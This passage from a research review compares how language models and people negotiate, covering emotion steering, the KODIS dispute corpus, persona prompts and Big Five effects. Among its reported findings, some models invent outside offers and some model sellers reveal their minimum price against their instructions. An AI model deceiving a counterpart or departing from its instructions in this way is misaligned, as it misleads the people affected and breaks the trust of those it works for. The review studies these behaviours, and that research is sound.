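The model seems to have stored the pleasantness as a feature of the zone rather than as a memory of having felt good or bad there. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it also changed the model's predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. In a negotiation, steering during the opponent's first offer might similarly make the model treat that opponent as unpleasant several turns later, without making it angrier with anyone else.

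The effect was almost absent in a base model and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. Post-training may therefore strengthen the link between emotional representations and choices, even though it makes the model sound more even-tempered.

### The same emotion from text and from inside

*Sparks of Rationality* compares steering with prompting, where the prompts contain emotional personas or short scenes, mostly in Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. The clearest difference came when the model chose between a certain sum and a gamble. Without emotion, it almost always chose whichever was worth more on average. With a fearful prompt it hardly ever gambled, however good the odds, and with an angry prompt it gambled more often, even when the gamble was worth less on average. Steering moved its choices in the same directions but by less, and the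 model still gambled more as the payoff improved. Frightened people also remain sensitive to what they could win, so steering came closer to the human pattern here than prompting did.

Steering also gave the model's written reasoning an emotional tone, whereas a model prompted to be fearful reasoned calmly about what a fearful person ought to do. This supports the suspicion that models treat emotion prompts partly as instructions to play a role, which may help explain why the angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* walked away from nearly every deal.

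But across all the tasks, steering moved Qwen3-4B in the human direction less consistently than prompts did. In one task, steering towards anger made the model give more help to welfare recipients, whereas angry people give less. In another, steering matched people better than prompting did. Steering towards sadness made the model avoid unknown odds less, as sad people do, while a sad prompt made it avoid them more.

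*Sparks of Rationality* also reports that Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair ultimatum offers under sadness and disgust, and gave more as a dictator under sadness, as people do. But the same model scored only 0.050 for alignment as an ultimatum responder in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The two teams built their directions differently, and one also used prompts. Familiarity may matter too, because *Sparks of Rationality* used a recognisable ultimatum game, while Lin and colleagues disguised theirs in stories about war games and workplaces. If the human-like result depends on the model recognising the game, it may not appear in an ordinary price negotiation.

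### From single choices to bargaining

None of these experiments steered a model during a full negotiation. The closest evidence that steering can change offers comes from an experiment on altruism, a personality trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by comparing its altruistic and selfish answers to moral dilemmas. In a dictator game with $100 to divide, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering against altruism did not reliably make the model selfish, and doing so strongly raised its offers.

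Steering a model more strongly along a direction for forgiveness led another model to rate its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious sum of about $30. A steered negotiator could likewise sound friendlier while offering worse terms.

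In bargaining, it can also be unclear whose emotion the researcher is changing. In Claude, the same direction can represent the anger of the user, of a character in a story or of the assistant. Lin and colleagues steered at every token, including those that described the other players, so their "angry" responder may have acted like an angry person, like someone facing an angry proposer, or like a mixture of the two. The first two should lead to different choices, because angry people tend to punish, while people facing anger often concede. A researcher could separate them by steering only while the model reads the opponent's message in one condition, and only while it writes its reply in another.

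## Comparing whole conversations with human ones

A responder in the ultimatum game who resents a $2 offer can only accept or reject it. In a conversation, the same person could complain, threaten to post a bad review or ask for an explanation, and the proposer could apologise, improve the offer or threaten back. A model might walk away as often as people do, even if its conversations go very differently from theirs. To detect such differences, researchers compare how anger rises and falls in model and human conversations, whether one side answers the other's threats with its own, and how offers change from turn to turn.

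### How human disputes turn angry

In KODIS, the corpus of human disputes over a basketball jersey, Hale and colleagues wrote the two roles so that the sides would disagree about the facts. The buyer believes the website advertised a Kobe Bryant jersey, and the seller believes it never named a player. Each has also posted a nasty review of the other. They argue about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise. Before the dispute, participants divided 100 points among these issues to show how much they cared about each, and their bonus depended on how many of those points they won. Neither side could make a final offer or walk away until they had exchanged eight messages.

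Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 of these disputes. About 19% ended without an agreement, compared with 3% in a similar corpus in which people negotiated deals rather than grievances. Participants reported how much frustration each side had expressed. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least.

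The researchers had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message to track anger turn by turn. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the two sides later agreed. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers responded angrily to the buyers' anger, and the buyers then became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers tended to return it.

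In one failed dispute, the buyer begins by politely asking for a refund. The seller accuses the buyer of lying and threatens to update the bad review, the buyer threatens to go to the Attorney General, and the seller walks away.

To match people, a model would need to become angrier or calmer depending on how the other side replies. The corpus doesn't prove that a seller's calmness causes agreement, since a seller may stay calm because the buyer is reasonable or because the two sides care about different issues.

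GPT-4o's emotion ratings seem to reflect what participants felt. Its average anger rating for a dispute had a correlation of 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported. In a sample of 406 disputes, its emotion ratings alone explained almost half of the variation in how buyers felt about the process and about the seller. In earlier work on deal-making, automatic ratings of anger explained only about 5% of the variation in people's satisfaction. Emotion seems to matter much more in disputes, so a model that gets emotion wrong is further from human behaviour in a dispute than when haggling over a price.

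### Interests, rights and power

People can press the same demand in different ways. A buyer who wants a refund can talk about the sick nephew, cite the law or threaten to ruin the seller's reputation. Kwon and colleagues classified these moves with a scheme that William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg proposed in 1988:

- **Interests:** the speaker refers to what someone needs or cares about, as in "I understand you want this refund because of your nephew."
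- **Rights:** the speaker appeals to a rule or to fairness, as in "According to the policy, I cannot give you a refund."
- **Power:** the speaker threatens or accuses, as in "You are a liar."

The scheme counts talk of interests as cooperative and appeals to rights and power as competitive. It also has labels for proposals, concessions, hopeful remarks, facts, procedure and anything left over.

GPT-4.1 labelled the conversations. Three people first tried to label 25 human conversations themselves but disagreed too often, so they instead judged whether a model's labels were right or wrong. This is easier, but it may make people more likely to accept a doubtful label. GPT-4.1's labels matched the resulting reference labels 81% of the time. The check covered only conversations between people, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 labels conversations between models, including its own.

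### The same dispute between two copies of a model

Kwon and colleagues compared 248 human disputes with 250 simulated disputes from each of four models. The prompts gave each side the KODIS story, plus priorities and a personality profile sampled to resemble those of the human participants.

In the table, a lower gap score means a closer match with people. Average anger is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's anger figure is the human average plus the reported gap, since all four models expressed more anger than people.

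| | Gap in how anger changes | Average anger | Gap in strategy | Walked away | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.29 | – | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.195 | 0.47 | 0.103 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.465 | 0.47 | 0.125 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.345 | 0.50 | 0.102 | 53% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.363 | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0% | 7.3 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how much anger it expressed and how that anger changed over the conversation. Claude's strategy was by far the closest to people's, but it expressed more than twice as much anger as they did. The models' anger varied less from one dispute to the next than people's did, although GPT-4.1 and Claude varied more than the other two models.

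The researchers also compared the models' wording with people's by counting words in categories such as politeness, power and money. In the categories related to interests, rights and power, the models were about equally far from people, with gaps from 0.036 for Gemini to 0.046 for Claude. Claude's vocabulary for these strategies was the least human even though its mix of strategies was the most human, which suggests that word counts are a poor guide to strategy. For words related to the dispute more generally, GPT-4.1 and Claude were closest to people, both with a gap of 0.021, and Gemini was furthest away at 0.053.

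The models came closest to people on a measure of how much the two sides pick up each other's wording. People scored 0.311, and every model was within 0.014 of that. This may be an easy test for a language model, since its input includes the other side's words when it writes each reply.

No model resembled people on every measure. Gemini walked away from more than half its disputes, and Claude from essentially none. Claude's result is particularly odd because it scored highest for anger but had the fewest failures, whereas angry human disputes are the most likely to fail. Claude's angry language may not affect its decisions the way anger affects people's, or Claude may have been less angry than its score suggests.

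The second explanation is plausible because a small automatic classifier scored the anger. In an example Claude dispute from Kwon and colleagues, the buyer acknowledges that both sides feel hurt and offers to remove a review in return for an apology. The classifier gave this message an anger score of 0.83, but gave only 0.15 to a message in which the seller refuses to apologise or pay a refund. It seems to respond to descriptions of harm even when the speaker is conciliatory, so a model that politely restates its grievance in every message could get high anger scores.

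Rakshit and colleagues found similar problems in a different small classifier, trained on Twitter posts. It labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. Its anger scores correlated at only 0.29 with participants' reported frustration, roughly half the figure for GPT-4o. In the Kwon experiment, a single classifier scored both people and models, so errors that affected both equally would cancel out, but errors caused by a model's writing style would not. Researchers should repeat the comparison with human readers before concluding that models are angrier than people.

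The strategy score has a different weakness because it ignores the order of messages. Suppose a quarter of the messages in each of two disputes are threats. In one, the seller answers every threat with another, and in the other, the buyer makes all the threats while the seller stays calm. The two disputes could get identical scores, although the human results suggest that the first is much more likely to fail. Claude's good score doesn't show that it returns threats as people do. Researchers could check this with the existing labels by comparing how often a threat follows another threat with how often one follows a calm message.

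Each model also argued only with a copy of itself, whereas each human dispute involved two different people. If a model tends to soften whenever the other side softens, both copies will do so and nearly every dispute will end in agreement. This could explain Claude's lack of walkouts, but it doesn't show how Claude would treat a stubborn human seller. The people in the comparison were role-playing, not settling real disputes.

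### How offers move

In a price negotiation, researchers can track each side's position in dollars without judging anyone's tone. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale from an earlier experiment with people in *LLM Rationalis?*. The asking price is $240,000. Privately, the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, so any price between those limits suits both. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of themselves.

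Negotiators often hold firm at first, give way in the middle and then hold firm again near their limit. Older formulas for concessions can describe a negotiator who speeds up or one who slows down, but not one who does both. Shah and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer on turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The offers are centred on d, b is half the total distance they move, a sets their pace, and c sets when they move fastest. For example, if a buyer has d = $228,000, b = $3,000, a = 1 and c = 3, the first five offers are about $225,100, $225,700, $228,000, $230,300 and $230,900. Most of the movement comes between the second and fourth offers.

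A rigidity index shows how concentrated the movement is:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the fast stretch between the curve's two sharpest bends. The buyer in the example scores 1 − 1.32/5 = 0.74. A score near 1 means nearly all the movement comes in a short burst, and a score near 0 means it is spread over the whole negotiation.

Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72 when they negotiated in ordinary language. Model sellers scored similarly, at 0.56 to 0.74, but model buyers scored only 0.01 to 0.39. Shah and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring buyer was too compliant. However, a buyer who never changes the offer produces a flat line, which many values of the parameter *a* fit equally well. A low score could therefore come from a buyer who conceded steadily or from one who barely changed the offer. The negotiations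 also lasted only about five or six turns, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four adjustable parameters.

People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1 nano at $228,500. All four models, when playing the buyer, anchored their offers at $225,000, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a failure to work out how much room there was to negotiate.

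A simpler explanation may be that the buyers were following their instructions. The buyer prompts printed in the paper set a target price of $225,000, but they come from a later part of the experiment, and this explanation holds only if the main experiment used the same target. The sellers' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because sellers played by several of the models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. This gave the buyer no reason to offer more.

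In that later part, the researchers varied the strength of each side's position. One buyer had young children, an impatient spouse and no other house in view, while another was an investor with several options. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1 nano at $233,800 or more. When the buyer had the stronger position, o4-mini settled at $235,000, the worst price the buyer could accept. No people played these versions, but the effect of anger on people depends heavily on who has more power. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on its bargaining position is unlikely to reproduce that pattern.

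The largest difference between people and models was in how they talked. GPT-4.1 labelled the strategy used in each turn, and about 30% of the human strategies involved active listening, such as asking about the other side's needs and responding to the answer. The figure was under 5% for every model. GPT-4.1 nano relied on an opening anchor and gradual concessions 50% of the time, compared with 18% for people.

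Some models and people also invented outside offers, for example by claiming to have another buyer. This made up 7% of strategies for o4-mini, 5% for GPT-4.1 nano and 3% for people. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human ones, but the gap in active listening is too large for a few wrong labels to explain. Four small models from one company are not enough to establish Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models don't negotiate better.

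Models and people may bargain differently even when they get similar results. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently and received their profit from one of their two games in real money. The researchers then gave groups of models the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. But people tended to propose even-handed trades, which the others often rejected, while GPT-4o proposed trades that favoured the other players, who usually accepted.

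### Tactics in Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe before the First World War. Players need allies to win, so they negotiate in private messages before all revealing their moves at once. Promises are not binding, so trust is valuable and betrayal is common.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for eight tactics in players' messages. Three concern the game (proposing moves, giving reasons and sharing information about other players) and five are social (building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, reassuring the other player and sharing personal thoughts). The researchers sampled 1,000 rounds of negotiation from games between people. They gave three small open-weight models the conversation and the state of the board, and asked each to reply to the last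 message. Another model labelled the tactics.

Magistral, the largest of the three models with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. A small Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the furthest from them, and it differed most in how often it proposed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did.

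Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages, which brought all three slightly closer to people overall. The models improved especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, and less in reassurance and personal thoughts. On one measure, the distance from people fell by 2.2% for the model that started furthest away and by 0.7% for Magistral.

When the researchers read the messages, they found rapport still lacking after training. The models relied on stock phrases such as "Let us continue to work together", while people joked, teased and admitted doubts. One human player wrote, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you." This is consistent with the label results, because the labels record only whether a message builds rapport, so a stock phrase counts as much as a joke.

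Training also seems to have changed the models' style very little, judging by a separate count of words related to credibility, argument and emotion. No rate changed by more than 0.017 in any of the three models, while the largest gap between a model and people was about 0.31.

The models learned from successful negotiators, who may not be typical, because the training messages came from rounds in which a player gained territory. Each model also wrote only one reply per conversation, so the experiment can't show whether a model would hold a grudge after an ally betrayed it, or how long it would take to trust that ally again.

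### When people negotiate with models

Companies already use chatbots to negotiate with suppliers over less important purchases, as Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) note in *Brave new procurement deals*. Conversations between copies of a model may be a poor guide to these negotiations, partly because people may treat a machine differently.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they could make a counter-offer, and if that failed too, the first player made a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's payoff to 60% of its previous value and the second player's to 40%.

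Working backwards gives the classical prediction. In the last stage, the first player could take all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, also worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 after one delay. The first player should therefore offer 16 points at the start, and the second player should accept.

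People offered more to another person than to the AI agent. They were about equally willing to accept an unfair offer from either, but became more willing to accept one from the agent when its earnings could go to another participant. People seem to care less about being fair to a machine, but they may accept a worse deal from it if rejecting the deal could hurt someone else. The players exchanged only offers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an angry or sympathetic message from the agent.

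Fu and colleagues also review experiments in which people bargained with machines. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Chen and Huang (2026) had people acting as retailers negotiate with language models acting as suppliers, and in most conditions the outcomes resembled those of negotiations between people. The models got higher prices when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only offers.

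Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, say the evidence is mixed on whether these kinds of negotiation are alike. They also argue that AI agents are less affected than people by how the other side behaves, and so can stay warm even when the other side is hostile. They see this as an advantage for experiments, because the agent keeps the manner the researcher chose. But it would also make agents less human-like, since human sellers in failed disputes became angrier when the buyer was angry. GPT-4, however, did react strongly to its partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it kept defecting after the partner had defected once.

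KODIS contains data that could help settle this. The software paired participants with GPT-4 when no human partner arrived within seven minutes, producing about 750 disputes between a person and a model. The instructions implied that the partner was human, and participants later reported whether they thought it was. Neither Hale and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues analysed these conversations. Comparing them with the disputes between two people could show whether GPT-4 answers a real person's anger with anger, and whether the person calms down when it doesn't.

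## Adding personas and personality traits

In the KODIS disputes, some buyers threaten the seller and others look for a compromise, partly because people have different personalities. Copies of a single model lack these differences, so researchers often add them with persona prompts, which give a model a character, personality profile or attitude to act out. For the model to stand in for people, a persona has to change its behaviour in the same way that the trait changes people's behaviour.

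### Ways to build a persona

The simplest persona is an attitude such as "cooperative" or "cunning", usually with a sentence or two of explanation. It is easy to write and tends to produce large differences. But like many emotion prompts, it may describe the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. Finding comparable people is also hard, because the usual personality questionnaires don't classify people as cunning or desperate.

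Personality traits make that comparison easier. Psychologists commonly describe people with the Big Five: openness (curiosity), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and changeable moods). Researchers choose adjectives that psychologists have linked to each trait and vary their strength, so that one agent is "very kind" and another "a bit unkind". Human participants can fill in a questionnaire about the same traits. Vaccaro and Curhan want finer control, such as setting an agent's warmth at 50 out of 100, but they warn that going from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80.

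Researchers can also give a model a real person's survey answers. This preserves the combinations of traits that occur in real people, and if the same person also plays the game, researchers can compare that person's choices directly with the model's. Letting a model invent the details is cheaper, but in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), the descriptions became more positive as the model added detail. This method may therefore be a poor way to create stubborn or resentful negotiators.

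### How personas change a negotiation

Attitudes can change negotiated prices a great deal. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 negotiations in which six models bought and sold an item. The item cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency called ZUP, and the buyer could pay up to 60. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50. Each side had one of six attitudes or none.

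| Persona | Wins as seller | Average price as seller | Wins as buyer | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| None | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much, especially for sellers.

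| Model | Wins as seller | Average price as seller | Wins as buyer | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 55.0 | 66% | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 53.7 | 50% | 49.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 53.5 | 63% | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 50.0 | 50% | 49.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 43.7 | 48% | 52.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 40.1 | 42% | 51.9 |

Some of the persona prompts prescribed tactics. In one example, a desperate seller was instructed to "Beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend." Sellers don't spend anything, so at least some of them seem to have received wording meant for buyers. This could explain why desperation lowered the average price by about 4 ZUP for buyers but didn't change it for sellers.

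No people played the game, despite the paper's title. Jeon and colleagues treat a stronger response to personas as a sign that a model is better at imitating people. On their measure of persona influence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.9 and GPT-4 Turbo 10.5. But we don't know how much the same attitudes would change the prices people agree on, so Claude's higher score could equally mean that it exaggerated them. The prices also don't look especially human. They averaged 59.5 when the seller won and 41.4 when the buyer won, so the winner took nearly all of the 20 ZUP available. In the house sale described earlier, people typically settled halfway between the two sides' limits.

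The wording of a persona can also inflate the effect of a trait. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over consumer products. They made agents disagreeable with adjectives from a standard psychological list, such as "very unkind", "very selfish" and "very harsh". A politer version described the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. The table shows how many of the 100 negotiations for each combination ended in a deal.

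| Persona | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| Very agreeable | 71% | 60% | 26% |
| Very disagreeable | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreeable, politer wording | 16% | 10% | 7% |

The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o moved from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% without a persona, but it almost never accepted an offer. With the politer wording, its deal rate fell by 21 points instead of 36, so over half of the effect remained. But even the politer wording doesn't isolate the trait's effect, because it includes "skeptical of consensus", which may itself discourage agreement.

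*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that personas reliably changed how models described their own personalities on questionnaires, but not how the models behaved in other tasks. Researchers therefore need to test whether a persona changes a model's behaviour in the negotiation itself.

### Do traits affect models as they affect people?

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* They reused the 248 human disputes from their earlier comparison, this time with the participants' Big Five scores. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash personalities sampled from the human distribution, describing each personality with 15 graded adjectives. They then ran disputes between two copies of each model, 500 for GPT-4o mini and 250 for each of the others.

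For people and models alike, the researchers estimated how each trait was related to the outcome when the other traits stayed the same:

score = constant + effects of one's own five traits + effects of the partner's five traits + effect of one's role

The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a negotiator won on the issues they cared about. No trait clearly predicted people's scores. Among the models, each extra unit of agreeableness lowered the score by 4.38 points in GPT-4o mini, 2.50 in Claude and 4.48 in Gemini.

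Agreeableness may still have a small effect in people that the study couldn't detect. The human estimate was a gain of 0.69 points, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2.6 to +4.0. The effects for GPT-4o mini and Gemini are outside that range, but Claude's is just inside it. This comparison assumes that a unit of agreeableness means the same thing for people and models, which is uncertain because the people answered a questionnaire and the models were given adjectives.

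The design of the simulation may also have produced part of the models' effect. In the human data, more agreeable people cared more about getting an apology, by 2.13 points of importance per unit of agreeableness. Kwon and colleagues built this link into the simulation by making the apology worth more to agreeable agents, while they set the value of the other issues at random. If two buyers both win a refund but no apology, and the apology was worth more points to the more agreeable buyer, that buyer scores lower for the same deal. If they had both won the apology but no refund, the more agreeable buyer would have scored higher.

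If the researchers used the human figure directly and each agent's values added up to 100, this link could change the score by at most about 2.1 points per unit of agreeableness. That is too little to explain the effect in GPT-4o mini or Gemini, but it could explain most of the effect in Claude. The agents were also told to press harder on the issues they valued more, so the link may have changed how they bargained as well as how they scored. Copying the link was reasonable in that the human scores also reflect it, but a second simulation in which the value of an apology doesn't depend on agreeableness would show how much of the effect comes from the personality prompt.

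For people, neuroticism was the only trait that predicted who accepted an offer. More neurotic people accepted less often and their partners accepted more often, and none of the models showed this pattern. The two human findings are probably the same result, because when a dispute ends in a deal, one side accepts an offer that the other side made. The estimates for a person's own neuroticism and for the partner's are almost exact opposites (−0.26 and 0.27), which would be expected if the analysis covered only disputes in which someone accepted. In that case, more neurotic people made the final offer more often, but didn't necessarily reach fewer deals. One extra unit of neuroticism would lower a person's chance of accepting from 50% to about 44%.

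The neuroticism result could also be a coincidence. The researchers tested about 20 effects of personality on people's scores, acceptances and walkouts, not counting such mirror images, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The models' failure to reproduce it is therefore weaker evidence against them than the penalty for agreeableness, which appeared in all three models.

The models matched people in some ways. More extraverted people used threats and appeals to rights more often, and so did more extraverted versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini. But agreeable versions of GPT-4o mini and Claude were less likely to turn a calm exchange hostile, while agreeableness had no clear effect on this in people.

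Research on other kinds of negotiation suggests why agreeableness might have lowered the models' scores but not the people's. Vaccaro and Curhan cite work by Barry and Friedman in which agreeable people did worse when one side's gain was the other side's loss, but not when both sides could gain by trading issues. The jersey dispute allows such trades, since one side may care most about the refund and the other about the reviews. The models may have learned that agreeable negotiators do worse, but not that this depends on the kind of negotiation.

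Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, also found a difference between simulated and real people. In their experiment, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. When GPT-4o played the candidate, it won fewer points if it was given an agreeable personality. When people played the candidate, agreeableness had only minor effects, and the AI's own characteristics mattered more. However, only 9 of the 116 people in these negotiations counted as low in agreeableness, so the experiment had little chance of finding an effect. People were more evenly split on extraversion, and the more extraverted ones won somewhat more points.

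In simpler games, whether personas affect models as personality affects people depends on which human study is used for comparison. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment in which low neuroticism and high openness predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when people played for real money. In another experiment, which used a repeated version of the game, agreeableness predicted cooperation. Agreeable personas also made GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperate more, which matches the second experiment but not the first. For the dictator game, *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) gradually varied the strength of three traits in a model with $100 to share. As in people, honesty and humility went with larger gifts and emotionality made no difference. The effects matched in direction and order, but this doesn't show that they were the right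 size.

### Agents with real people's survey answers

Giving models people's survey answers made them play the ultimatum game more like people, mainly as responders. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) created 1,000 agents, each with the data of one American survey participant, including 21 measures of economic behaviour such as trust, altruism and attitudes to risk. They compared the agents' play with results from an earlier human experiment.

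Without personas, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100. With personas, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Personas reduced the distance between model and human responses by 69% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For proposals, they reduced it by only 13–23%. Gemini did better with six of the measures, which cut the distance by 64% for responses and 33% for proposals. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini may take a long list of traits too literally and reject too many offers.

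The personas came close to giving responders the answer, because the measures included how willing a person was to punish others and how much they disliked having less than others. The improvement may also have come from variety alone. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the agents were nearly identical without personas, and almost any varied descriptions would have spread out their answers. Giving the agents equally varied but irrelevant descriptions, such as lists of hobbies, would test this.

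The survey participants and the ultimatum players were also different people, so the experiment can't show whether an agent acts like the person it represents. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, although not with bargaining. They built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes.

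The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 out of 1 for how close their answers were to the person's, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore did not come from information about the individual. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

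Longer interviews may work better, but economic games seem to be a weak point for them too. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the interview-based agents described earlier scored 0.80 when predicting their interviewees' Big Five answers but 0.66 when predicting the same people's choices in economic games.

### One persona in four kinds of conversation

People don't express a trait equally in every situation. A sociable person may joke with friends but be curt when demanding a refund. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested whether models also express a trait differently depending on the situation. They gave one of two agents a high or low level of one Big Five trait and used the same prompt for small talk, the KODIS dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The other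 agent had no persona.

Another model rated the agents' personalities, and it distinguished high and low versions of a trait more easily in small talk and the joint decision than in the dispute and the conversation about distress. Some effects on agreement also seemed to change direction between situations. In the joint decision, 80% of the highly extraverted agents reached agreement, compared with 40% of those low in extraversion. In the dispute, the figures were 10% and 20%.

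Han and colleagues interpret this as human-like flexibility, but they had no human conversations to compare it with. Conflict may simply make any agent sound tense, which would hide differences between personas. The behavioural results also rest on little data. Every agreement rate was a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so a single conversation could account for the reversal in the dispute.

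The agents' word counts don't fit the idea of flexibility well. The highly agreeable agents scored 10.3 for positive emotional words in small talk, in the angry dispute and with the person in distress, and 10.4 in the joint decision. The disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7 in all four situations. A person who used as many positive words in a quarrel as in small talk would seem odd.

### Caricature

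A persona becomes a caricature when a model expresses its traits more strongly and more uniformly than people do. Suppose agreeable buyers give up between 10% and 60% of a refund and disagreeable buyers between 0% and 50%. The two groups differ on average, but many disagreeable buyers give up more than many agreeable ones. If a model makes every agreeable buyer give up 60% and every disagreeable buyer give up nothing, it reproduces the direction of the difference but not the overlap between the groups.

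*Shachi* (2025) describes CoMPosT, a framework by Cheng and colleagues that evaluates personas on two measures. Individuation is how easily one can distinguish a persona from the model's default behaviour, and exaggeration is how much the model amplifies the features associated with the persona and the topic. A good persona has high individuation and low exaggeration.

Asking whether readers can recognise a trait tests only whether agents can be told apart. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), experts rated GPT-4o agents at 4.53 to 4.80 out of 5 for the trait each was supposed to show. The researchers had told the agents to be extremely high in that trait, so the ratings confirm that the agents followed the instruction. Most people's traits are not extreme, and an expert might find them much harder to identify from a short conversation.

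Whether a model caricatures people or produces digital twins that are too similar to one another can depend on the kind of persona it is given. A few strong adjectives push a model towards an extreme, while hundreds of survey answers may leave it close to its default. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made personas less distinct, both in the models' internal activity and in their behaviour.

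*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that more detailed and realistic profiles bring a simulated population closer to human norms. But it measured the distribution of personality scores, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues also looked at behaviour. Agents could have a realistic range of personality scores and still bargain much like one another, especially since personas change how models describe themselves more reliably than how they act.

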